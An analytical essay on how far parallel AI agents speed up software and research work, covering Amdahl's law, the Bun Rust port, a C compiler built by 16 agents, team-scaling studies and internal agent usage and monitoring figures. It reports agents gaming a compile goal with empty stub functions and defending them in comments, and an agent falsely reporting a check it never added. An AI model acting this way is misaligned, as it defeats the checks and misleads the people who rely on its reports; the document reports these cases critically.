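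Screens designed for people slow agents down, but the delay is shrinking quickly. The 12-minute formatting job and Astra's 89.5-second average are only about 15 months apart. Software owners can also remove much of the delay by letting agents send commands directly, without the screen. Agents could then write programs, as they did in the office study, which would probably speed them up much more than any of the changes in the table did.

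## Many agents on one software project

A company can start fifty agents almost as easily as one, but fifty agents rarely finish a job fifty times sooner. They come close when the job consists of separate tasks, like METR's example of a thousand one-hour mathematics problems. With one agent per problem, the whole set takes about as long as the slowest problem. METR contrasts this with debugging a complex system, which can't be divided this way.

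In most software projects, agents can do some of the work side by side, but some of it has to wait until other work is finished.

### Amdahl's law for a team

Let *p* be the share of a project that agents can do side by side, and 1 − *p* the share that has to happen in order. With *N* agents, the project goes

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / N)

times as fast as with one. This is Amdahl's law again, which earlier showed how much faster text generation speeds up a whole task. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 hours, and 90 of those hours divide evenly. Fifty agents need 10 hours for the ordered part and 1.8 hours for the rest. That makes 11.8 hours, or 8.5 times as fast. A thousand agents need 10.1 hours, and no number of agents can get below 10, so the speedup never reaches 10 times.

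| Share that agents can do side by side | 4 agents | 16 agents | 50 agents | 1,000 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 3.1 | 6.4 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 3.9 | 13.9 | 33.6 | 91 | 100 |

For a group of 50, raising the share from 90 to 99 percent does far more than adding 950 agents.

The same fifty agents could also finish fifty unrelated 100-hour projects in 100 hours. Their throughput would be 50 times that of one agent, but no project would finish sooner. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) connects this use of extra agents to Gustafson's law, which describes doing more work in the same time rather than the same work in less time.

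Amdahl's law gives a best-case speedup because it assumes that coordination takes no time. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) measured how much faster teams of different sizes finished the same work than one agent did. Even on highly parallel work, the teams' speedups stayed well below the best case. A possible reason comes from Brooks's law, a 1975 rule about human programmers. The number of pairs who may need to talk to each other grows roughly with the square of the group's size, from 6 pairs among 4 workers to 2,016 among 64.

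Even a little coordination time per agent limits how many agents are worth adding. If each agent in the 100-hour example adds six minutes of coordination, a team of 30 finishes fastest, in 16 hours. Fifty agents take nearly 17 hours, and 200 take more than 30 hours, which is longer than five agents would need.

### Porting Bun to Rust in 11 days

The best-documented large project by a group of agents is the conversion of Bun, a program that runs, packages and tests JavaScript code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig to Rust in 11 days in May. Zig leaves programmers to release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so had caused many of Bun's crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects a large share of such mistakes. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December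 2025. He used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

He kept the old program's structure and translated it file by file, which made the job easy to divide. The 1,448 files still had to fit together, so he first spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then worked out how long each piece of memory in the program had to last and recorded it in a table. Using both documents, agents translating different files could make compatible choices without exchanging messages. Sumner tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

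About 50 workflows did the work. Each was a script that handed out tasks to agents in a loop. One agent did a task, two others looked for faults in the result, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, four workflows ran at once with 16 agents each. When these 64 agents were fixing compiler errors, they worked in 16 groups of four, so the number of parallel workers in Amdahl's formula for that stage is 16.

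Two minutes into the full run, the agents were disrupting each other's work with commands that shelve or discard everyone's unsaved changes. A separate copy of the project for each agent would have filled the disk, so Sumner banned those commands and divided the agents among four copies. He also banned slow commands, but a single slow search could still freeze the disk for minutes because he had forgotten to raise a speed setting.

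Agents wrote the Rust code in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*. At the peak, they wrote about 1,300 lines a minute, though none of the code worked yet. Sumner counted about 16,000 compiler errors, which took roughly another 12 hours to fix. The errors were easy to divide among agents because they were spread over about 100 separate parts of the program.

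Most of the remaining time went on tests. Bun already had a test suite with more than a million checks, and because its developers had written it in TypeScript, it worked on the Rust version unchanged. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had dropped from 972 to 23. The Linux version took another day and a half to pass every test, and the Windows version took longer. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. He reports that nobody deleted or skipped any tests.

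The agents' pace, measured in commits (saved changes), was uneven. Of the 6,502 commits, they made 3,806 on May 6, when they were fixing compiler errors and starting on the tests, and 127 on May 13, the day before the merge. Commits are a crude measure, since one late repair can be harder than a hundred early ones. Still, the pattern fits a project that began with thousands of separate pieces and ended with a few problems that only appeared when the whole program ran.

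### What the 11 days replaced

Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. Nobody timed people doing it, and he says his team would never have done it by hand. If his estimate is right, the agents were about 33 times as fast in calendar time.

The model wrote 690 million tokens. At Epoch AI's rate of 100,000 to 1 million tokens for each hour of human work, the port would have taken people roughly 690 to 6,900 hours. Sumner's estimate comes to about 6,000 hours, near the top of that range. At the bottom, three engineers would have finished in under six weeks, and the agents would have been less than 4 times as fast. That rate comes from an older model and different tasks, so it can't show which end of the range is more accurate.

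The tokens cost around $165,000 at the prices Anthropic charges customers. At Epoch AI's rate of $50 to $100 an hour for a programmer, 6,000 hours of human work would cost $300,000 to $600,000, two to four times as much. The saving in money is much smaller than the saving in calendar time, and the money comparison leaves out Sumner's own time. He spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows, reading their output and having Claude change the scripts when something went wrong.

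Some of those corrections were important. When he asked agents to make every part of the program compile, they replaced the functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments defending their workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem was gone within a few hours. If nobody had read the output, the workflows might have kept producing code that compiled but did nothing.

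If all 64 agents had run for the whole 11 days, each would have written about 11 tokens a second on average. Current models produce 30 to 60 tokens a second while writing, so the agents probably spent most of their time reading, running programs or waiting, or were not all running. A model that wrote twice as fast would have shortened the port by much less than half.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

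An earlier project at Anthropic started from scratch, whereas the Bun port translated existing code. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (February 2026), Nicholas Carlini describes how 16 agents without internet access used Rust to write a C compiler, a program that turns C source code into instructions a processor can run.

| | Bun port | C compiler |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Fable 5, before release | Claude Opus 4.6 |
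| Agents at once | about 64 at the peak | 16 |
| Duration | 11 days | two weeks |
| Tokens written | 690 million | 140 million |
| Cost at customer prices | about $165,000 | just under $20,000 |
| Size of the result | about 1 million lines added | 100,000 lines |
| Human time for the same work | estimated, not timed | no figure |

Building the compiler took nearly 2,000 sessions, and each began with an agent that had no memory of the earlier ones. If the 16 agents ran around the clock, a session lasted about 2.7 hours on average. Carlini assigned no agent to manage the others. An agent claimed a task by saving a small text file with the task's name in a shared folder. If two agents tried to claim the same task, the version-control software accepted only one file, and the other agent had to choose another task.

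This worked well while the agents were getting the compiler through standard test suites, because each could choose a different failing test. Once about 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent tried to get a different small open-source program to compile.

Then the agents began compiling the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel is one large program, and a single compiler bug can stop it from working. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' fixes, so sixteen agents made no more progress than one would have. In Amdahl's terms, the share of the work they could do in parallel had fallen to about zero.

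Carlini solved this with GCC, an established C compiler that he knew to be correct. His new test program compiled most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler. If the kernel worked, the files compiled with the agents' compiler were not at fault. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again to narrow down the source of the bug. This let different agents find and fix different bugs in different files. Some bugs appeared only when the agents' compiler compiled both files in a particular pair, and finding those pairs took a further search.

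How much of a job agents can share therefore depends partly on how someone sets up the work. Carlini found a way to split up a task that agents could not share at first, but he needed a finished compiler to do it. A team building something with no working equivalent would not have had that option.

The compiler can build a version of Linux that starts up on three types of processor, though on ordinary PCs it relies on GCC for one early step. It also passes 99 percent of most compiler test suites. The programs it produces run less efficiently than GCC's, even when GCC's optimizations are turned off. Carlini thought the project cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write the compiler himself, but he didn't estimate how long that would have taken.

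### When agents wait for each other

Locks, which reserve a task or file for one agent at a time, don't always work as well as they did for Carlini. Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, let agents coordinate through one shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from taking the same task. Some agents held the lock too long or never released it. Even when the lock worked properly, twenty agents did only as much as two or three, because most of them were waiting. Carlini's locks may have worked better because each agent claimed a separate small file, so only agents that wanted the same task collided.

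Cursor later replaced this arrangement with a hierarchy. In his summary, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) writes that planning agents created tasks, working agents carried them out, and a judging agent decided at the end of each cycle whether the project was finished. Hundreds of agents wrote over a million lines of code this way, which shows they could work at the same time, but lines of code are a poor measure of how much sooner a project is done.

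### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

Companies choose which projects to describe, and none of these accounts compares a team with a single agent on the same work. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made that comparison on six benchmarks. They tested one agent against four kinds of team:

- agents that worked separately, with their answers simply put together at the end
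- agents that reported to a coordinating agent, which divided the work and checked it
- agents that debated with each other
- a mixture of coordination and debate

The agents ran on nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had the same instructions, tools and total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows average scores and how much each differs from the single agent's score.

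| Benchmark | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% | +2% | −19% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% | −39% | −70% |

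Averaged over all the benchmarks and teams, the change was −0.3 percent.

The financial questions were easy to divide into parts. One agent could read regulatory news, another could read company filings, and a third could read reports on operations. The coordinator then combined what they found. A single agent had to search these sources one after another and often didn't look far enough.

In Minecraft, a game in which players make objects from raw materials, each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and made the wall. A team had one agent look up the recipe, another check the available materials and a third make the wall. The first two jobs did not need their own agents, because the recipe took one quick search and every agent could already see the materials. The messages between agents used up computing budget that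 the single agent spent on the task.

The agents that worked separately were the weakest team on five of the six benchmarks. Nobody checked their answers before combining them, whereas in the parallel attempts described in the section on professional work, software picks out a successful one.

Kim and colleagues measured success, not elapsed time, but their counts of turns (rounds of a model responding) give a rough idea of the time. A single agent took 7.2 turns on average. Three agents that debated took 26.1 in total, or 8.7 each, so even working simultaneously they would have needed more rounds than one agent. Three agents working separately took 3.8 turns each and would have finished in about half the time, but they succeeded 37 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for the single agent. The debating team could still have been quicker than the single agent if its turns were shorter.

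The equal budget also limits the teams. It suits a company that wants the best result for its money, but someone who cares only about speed would give ten agents ten times the budget, and the study doesn't show what would happen then. The software-repair and command-line results come from only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team, so small differences there mean little.

The pattern that held up best was that adding agents usually didn't help, and often hurt, when a single agent already succeeded on more than about 45 percent of the tasks. Newer models are well above that level on many of these benchmarks. If the pattern still holds, teams will become less useful on tasks of this size as models improve, and more useful on work that is too large for one agent.

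### Two agents changing the same code

The Bun port avoided most conflicts because each agent had its own file. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when agents have to change the same part of a program. It used 652 tasks built from 12 open-source programs. In each task, two agents had to add one feature each, and a person had already written code showing that the two features were compatible. The agents worked on separate copies of the program and could message each other at any time. A script then merged their changes and ran the tests for both features.

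With GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5, pairs of agents succeeded on 25 percent of the tasks, about half the rate of one agent that built both features alone. If a pair took half as long per attempt, it would still need about twice as many attempts per success. On average it would therefore produce a working result no sooner than one agent, and it would use about twice the computing. This assumes that attempts are independent and that checking them takes no time or computing.

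Larger groups did worse. On 46 of the tasks, the success rate was 68.6 percent with two agents, 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. Some drop is expected because a larger group presumably has more features to get right. If each feature had the same independent chance of working, the two-agent result would imply about 57 percent for three agents and 47 percent for four. The actual rates were much lower, which suggests that coordination became harder.

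Agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which helped them avoid editing the same lines of code but did not raise the success rate. In one failed task, an agent promised to add a check at particular lines and later reported doing so, but the merged program did not contain the check. Its partner could not see the first agent's copy of the code and had relied on the promise. In another failed task, two agents agreed who would edit which lines but never discussed the values their code should use.

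Khatua and colleagues chose tasks where conflicts were likely, and the reference solutions overlapped in 77 percent of them. A manager dividing up real work would try to avoid such overlaps. The agents also couldn't test and repair the merged program, which the agents on Bun and the C compiler did constantly. So the results apply more to badly divided work than to teams in general. When two agents agreed on a plan in the first message, conflicts occurred in 29 percent of cases instead of 52 percent, which is consistent with Sumner's decision to spend hours on his guide.

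Two studies from November 2026 tested larger groups. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) had groups of different sizes build web applications. Token use per agent fell as groups grew to about eight agents, then rose. The study does not report time, but if an agent's working time follows its token use, groups larger than eight would have taken longer.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) divided 100 agents into teams that worked on the same task in parallel. Teams of intermediate size scored best, ahead of both 100 separate attempts and one team of 100. Twenty agents working separately achieved 60 to 94 percent of the improvement that about 100 would bring.

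### What the project accounts leave out

The $20,000 for the C compiler covers only the run that worked. Carlini had given the same project to earlier models in the Claude 4 series. Most could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program. He does not say what those attempts cost. They were experiments on weaker models, so it would be unfair to add their whole cost to the final bill. But anyone choosing a project for agents today has to guess whether the agents can complete it, and companies have little reason to write about projects that failed.

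People had done much of the hardest work in advance. Programmers had spent years writing Bun's tests and the compiler test suites. Both projects also had an existing program to check results against, the old Zig program for Bun and GCC for the C compiler. A new product has no such tests or program, so somebody has to decide what it should do before an agent can test it. Chris Lattner, who created the LLVM compiler project, reviewed the C compiler and was generally impressed. Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, highlights Lattner's view that automating coding makes design and stewardship more important.

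Passing the tests did not finish the Bun port either. Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that worked in the Zig version and broke in the Rust one. His team has fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in the two languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig always runs the code inside a certain kind of check, but Rust's nearest equivalent drops the whole check from the version that users receive. One of these checks contained code that updated a list Bun needed, so the feature failed only in the users' version.

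After the merge, the team ran 11 rounds of security review and set up continuous testing with random inputs, which led to about 15 further repairs. Claude Code began using the Rust version on June 17, about 45 days after the port began. On July 19, 77 days after the start, Willison (2026) noted that the Rust version still hadn't appeared in a numbered release outside Bun's test channel.

If Sumner's estimate of a year for three engineers is the right comparison, the port was 33 times as fast up to the merge, 8 times as fast up to its use in Claude Code, and less than 5 times as fast up to a general release. Engineers working by hand would also have needed time for regressions and security reviews, and it is unclear whether his estimate includes that time. The team was also fixing other bugs and shrinking the program during those weeks, so the later ratios are probably too low.

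Nobody can yet measure how much work this code will take to maintain. About 4 percent of Bun's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where the compiler's memory checks don't fully apply, and Sumner expects to reduce that gradually. He finds the new code as easy to follow as the old because it has the same structure. Carlini's compiler was harder to extend. By the end, new features and bug fixes frequently broke things that had worked, and he tried hard to remove several of its limitations without fully succeeding. Sixteen agents had written 100,000 lines in two weeks, but by then more agent time added little.

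## Agent hours and finished work inside companies

The Bun port and the C compiler had test suites that showed how close they were to being done. A company whose whole staff uses agents has no equivalent, so it publishes what it can count. This may be running time (how long agents worked) or activity (what they produced along the way, such as code and experiments). Finished output, meaning work that somebody accepts and keeps using, is much harder to count.

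### What 3.1 agent-workdays measures

In September 2026 OpenAI published the running time of the agents its research staff use. Until June, these agents ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August they had reached 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, or about one agent running around the clock for each person at work.

The count covers most but not all of the staff's agent use. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including managers and people who build infrastructure. OpenAI also tracks how many agents people run at once, and includes subagents, which are agents that other agents start, in that number. It isn't clear whether the 3.1 figure includes them, and that could change it a good deal. If an agent splits a one-hour job among four subagents that each take half an hour, the job finishes sooner but the total running time doubles.

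Total running time can also change when the amount of work done does not. The desktop agent that spent 27 minutes in a loop would have added 27 minutes to the total. A model that did the same jobs twice as fast would halve the total, unless the staff gave it more jobs.

The 3.1 figure doesn't measure the value or quality of the agents' work. It may sound like three additional researchers, as Jungco (2026) notes in *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, but it would mean that only if an hour of an agent's running time were worth an hour of a researcher's. OpenAI's essay about its business, *The work now within reach*, nevertheless repeats the figure in a passage arguing that better models make more work worth doing.

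The average also doesn't show how unevenly people use agents. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The top tenth therefore add at least $700 a day to the average, which may well be more than the median researcher's total. A typical researcher probably runs much less than one agent around the clock, while a few run many. In June, OpenAI reported that the heaviest 1 percent of Codex users on its staff regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work a day, which requires at least three agents running at once for part of the day.

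At Epoch AI's rate of $50 to $100 for a programmer's hour, $600 would buy 6 to 12 hours of human programming and $7,000 would buy 70 to 140. But OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, so its researchers' usage doesn't show that anyone thought the work was worth those amounts.

### How often people step in

OpenAI also used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose from January to July at several levels of difficulty, but over half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person 4 to 8 hours needed at least one human intervention. The analysis leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

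An intervention might be one sentence or an afternoon of help, so the figure doesn't show how much human time the agents used. Waiting for even a short one can delay an agent that runs overnight. Suppose an agent starts a two-hour job at six in the evening and gets stuck after an hour. If the researcher answers at nine the next morning, the job finishes at ten, 16 hours after it began.

### Thirty thousand agents at Anthropic

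In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 research and engineering agents running at any given moment on its main internal platform, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. That many agents would run for 720,000 hours a day, or 90,000 eight-hour agent-workdays. That would be 9 agent-workdays per person each day if 10,000 people used the platform, or 30 if 3,000 did.

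Either ratio would be well above OpenAI's 3.1, but the companies may be counting different things. OpenAI adds up running time, while Anthropic counts the agents working at a given moment. The coding sessions in *TraceLab* spent 92 percent of their time waiting for people, so a count that includes open but idle sessions can be many times higher than one that excludes them.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic's monitoring software checked more than a billion agent decisions in August. If all those decisions came from those 30,000 agents, each agent made about one every 80 seconds. The software checks every action before the agent carries it out, and it blocked about one decision in 47,000. A separate system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 cases a week reached a person. At this scale, people cannot check each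 step agents take and can check only some of the results.

Anthropic also reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. The rating uses an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

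Anthropic rated itself using internal records such as Slack messages and documents. This kind of rating may give too little weight to work that leaves few written traces, such as thinking about what to try next.

The index measures who does the work but not how fast they do it. If the 26 percent had taken up 26 percent of people's time, and Claude now did it instantly and without supervision, the overall speedup would be only 1.35 times by Amdahl's law. The rest of the work has probably become faster too, since Claude takes part in most of it, but the index doesn't measure by how much.

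### Twice as many pull requests

The most detailed evidence on activity comes from a mid-sized software company that let outside researchers study its records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. Developers there submit their work as pull requests, sets of proposed code changes that a colleague usually reviews before they are merged into the program. In June 2025 the chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers could use commercial coding tools without a spending limit.

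Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, average output rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Not all of that increase came from AI, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after the developer started using AI tools, relative to coworkers in the same month whose use hadn't changed. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by 1.46. Output rose by about 12 percent when a developer started using AI and grew with further use.

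The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start and how heavily to use the tools, and productive people may use them more. One version of the analysis put the average effect of adopting AI at 42 percent. Two methods that compare each new user only with developers who hadn't started yet gave 14 and 18 percent, and neither result was statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

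Developers don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this can encourage. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and developers were active on only about one more day a month. The researchers could not measure how much the extra code accomplished.

Between July 2025 and April 2026, the monthly cost of Claude Code tokens per developer rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7 times. If AI explains the whole rise in pull requests since early 2025, each extra one in April cost about $37 in tokens. On the 1.46 estimate, each cost about $61, still roughly the price of an hour of a programmer's time. OpenAI's median researcher uses $856 of computing in less than a day and a half.

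### Who reviews the extra code

By April 2026, AI had written about 90 percent of the company's pull requests. The total number had grown 3.1 times since early 2025, partly because more developers were contributing, but the number of people reviewing them had grown only 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that got an automated AI review rose from about 19 to about 84 percent. Reviewers also became less thorough, with the share of pull requests that got a written review comment falling from about 39 to 21 percent.

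Combining the shares with the total volume shows that the number of pull requests with a commented human review grew about 1.7-fold, not much more than the number of reviewers, while the number that nobody reviewed grew about ninefold. If the company had kept commented reviews at 39 percent of its pull requests, the same reviewing effort would have covered only 1.7 times the original volume instead of 3.1 times, so part of the gain in activity came from checking a smaller share of pull requests.

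Less checking did not cause an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not later reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature soon after merging AI-written code. But these measures miss defects nobody has noticed yet, and He and colleagues say they can't rule out a cost to quality. The company was also a favorable case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new programs. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain from adopting AI was about 12 percent and not statistically significant.

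Public AI projects show a similar pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the open-source code of 224 organizations. Someone other than the submitter reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. The gap disappears when weighted by contributor, so it probably comes from a few people who submit many pull requests. Among "fleet operators", who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. The researchers could not yet detect any AI use in early 2024, so part of the gap between fleet operators and other contributors predates the agents.

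Human code review has also become the bottleneck at Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*.

### From code to software that people use

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gains from AI tools from the first line of code to the released program, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own.

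| Measure | Increase after adopting all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Developers saved 180 percent more changes but published only 30 percent more releases, so there were about 2.2 times as many saved changes per release. Some releases probably contained more improvements than before, which a count of releases misses, and some code probably never reached users. The data also leave out most internal software, and a company that runs its product on its own servers can update it every day without publishing a release.

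Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gain with a formula for how each stage of production combines the output of the stage before, *A*, with human effort, *H*. With equal weights on the two, it is

Y = (½A^ρ + ½H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. Their estimate of 0.25 is very low and gives ρ = −3. If human effort stays at 1 and *A* rises from 1 to 2.5, output rises only to 1.23. Even unlimited code would raise it only to 1.26. If AI output could replace human effort completely, raising *A* to 2.5 would raise output to 1.75. The equal weights are illustrative, but output has a ceiling under any weights when σ is below 1. Agents can raise the ceiling by taking over some of the human effort at the later stages, as the AI reviewers did in the company that He and colleagues studied.

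Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the new software. Since mid-2025 the number of new apps has risen sharply on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store, more mildly on Google Play, and hardly at all on SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months, measured by ratings or downloads, did not rise on any of the four, and a larger share of the apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be worse, or people may need time to find them, but the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

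Research inside an AI company has limits, but the size of an app's audience isn't one of them, so the flat usage figures are weak evidence of whether agents speed up AI development.

### Decisions and computing capacity

OpenAI found that its staff's agents wrote more in every category of research work between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of their output. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to scale up a model. If agents produce five times as many results, a researcher still has to choose among them, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort.

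In August 2026, OpenAI ran more experiments per active experimenter than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. Agents may have helped, but experiments also need chips, and the company's computing capacity grew a lot over that period, so the rise can't be credited to agents alone.

On August 7, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. Over the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analyzed fell by 59.2 percent, but other models took up about 85 percent of the freed computing. This suggests that many experiments were waiting for chips. When chips are this scarce, an agent that prepares experiments faster mostly lengthens the queue, unless it also helps researchers choose better experiments or reduces the computing each one needs.

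Agents can save time that none of these counts include. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers with failing experiments. Staff report that agents are very good at this troubleshooting. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team dropped its sessions to work on other improvements. A researcher who gets an answer at once saves the time spent waiting for a colleague, even if the agent ran for only a few minutes.

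### What a better measure would record

OpenAI says measures closer to research progress, such as how often agents succeed at their tasks, could be more useful than the amount of code but are harder to build. A good record of each request would include the time people spent writing it, steering the agent and reviewing the result, along with the computing used by failed attempts and the calendar time until someone accepted the work. With those numbers, a company could calculate the success-adjusted ratio for its own work instead of using GDPval's review times.

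The record should also show whether the work lasted. Popescu, Gros and colleagues (2026) found in *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* that developers rewrite or replace agent-written code more than code written by people. An accepted change saves less time than it first appears to if somebody has to redo it later.

Even a complete record needs a comparison with the same kind of work done without agents. He and colleagues compared each developer's output with their earlier output, which suits work that comes in countable units. Research doesn't come in countable units, so the nearest equivalent is to compare how quickly a company's models improve with how quickly they would have improved without AI help.

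Outsiders rarely get the data to estimate that. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes the evidence on automated AI research as coming almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. In one exception, METR examined Anthropic from the inside between August and October 2026, using internal data, benchmark scores for unreleased models and staff interviews. Globaia (2026), which republishes METR's charts, summarizes the result as roughly twice the pace of progress. The estimate concerns well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to abilities that are harder to test.

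## How many agents the available chips could run

Chips limit how many agents a company can run, just as they limited OpenAI's experiments in August. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough chips to run about 7 million human-equivalent workers, with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. A human-equivalent worker is AI output that matches one person's working day, counting only tasks the models can do. Jobs also include work that the models couldn't do with any number of chips, so OpenAI could not have replaced 7 million employees.

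The estimate matters for forecasts of very rapid economic growth, which assume that the number of AI workers can double in a year while the number of people can't. Seven million agents would be more than three times the staff of the world's largest employer, but the world's workforce is hundreds of times larger than that. Epoch AI thinks about 10,000 people work at the leading AI companies, and seven million is about 700 times as many, so the agents could make the most difference if companies used them for AI research.

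### Nineteen trillion tokens a day

Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's daily token output in two ways, the first of which starts from the number of chips. Using press reports, Epoch AI put OpenAI's computing power at the equivalent of 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, with about 44 percent of it, or the equivalent of 480,000 H100s, running models for users. It assumed those chips achieve 5 to 30 percent of their rated speed, which gives about 10²⁵ arithmetic operations a day.

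For each token, GPT-5 does about two operations per active weight (a weight the model uses for that token). Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 has 50 to 300 billion active weights, so a token takes 100 to 600 billion operations. Dividing 10²⁵ operations a day by that range gives 17 to 100 trillion tokens a day.

The second method starts from usage. People sent ChatGPT 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, 5.8 times as many as a year earlier, so Epoch AI expected about 4 billion a day by September. At 4,000 tokens per message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day, and adding a quarter for API use gives 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of about 19 trillion.

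Epoch AI checked the 19 trillion figure against Google's models, which were processing about 35 trillion tokens a day. This supports the figure less than it seems to, because Google's total very likely includes the tokens the models read, according to a later Epoch AI study. At that study's assumed ratio of eight tokens read for each one written, Google's models were writing only about 4 trillion tokens a day, and OpenAI's would have been writing about five times as much.

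### From tokens to workers

The number of workers the chips could match depends on how many tokens equal a person's working day. Epoch AI puts eight hours of human thinking at 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens would equal about 80 million workers. GPT-5's token use on METR's tasks comes to 800,000 to 8 million for a working day, so the same output would equal only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

Epoch AI combined the two conversions and got a median of 7 million, or about 2.7 million tokens per working day. The token figure is near the middle of the range from METR's tasks, so the much higher figure from human thinking speed seems to have affected the top of the interval more than the median.

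The table shows how much each uncertain input changes the number of workers when the others stay fixed.

| Input | Range | Effect on the number of workers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total computing power | 0.8 to 1.4 million H100 equivalents | 1.8-fold |
| Share of the chips' rated speed achieved | 5 to 30% | 6-fold |
| GPT-5's active weights | 50 to 300 billion | 6-fold |
| Tokens per human working day | 240,000 to 8 million | 33-fold |

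The last input, the number of tokens agents use on ordinary work, adds by far the most uncertainty. Better information about OpenAI's chips would hardly narrow the estimate.

These inputs leave out the time people spend checking the output. In GDPval, reviewing a piece of work took 27 percent as long as doing it. At that rate, checking the work of 7 million AI workers would take about 1.9 million people.

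### Comparing chips with brains

An older way of counting AI workers divides a company's computing power by an estimate of the brain's, without counting tokens. If a brain does 10¹⁵ operations a second, it does 8.6 × 10¹⁹ in a day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ operations a day would match about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000.

Epoch AI's note describes the brain method's result of 116,000 as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but its estimate of 7 million is only about 60 times as large. A factor of 500 would fit an estimate of 58 million workers, so the note may refer to a different version of the calculation. The brain method also counts a brain running for 24 hours a day, while Epoch AI's workers work eight. Counting eight hours of brain activity per worker raises the brain method's result to about 350,000 workers and reduces the gap to a factor of 20.

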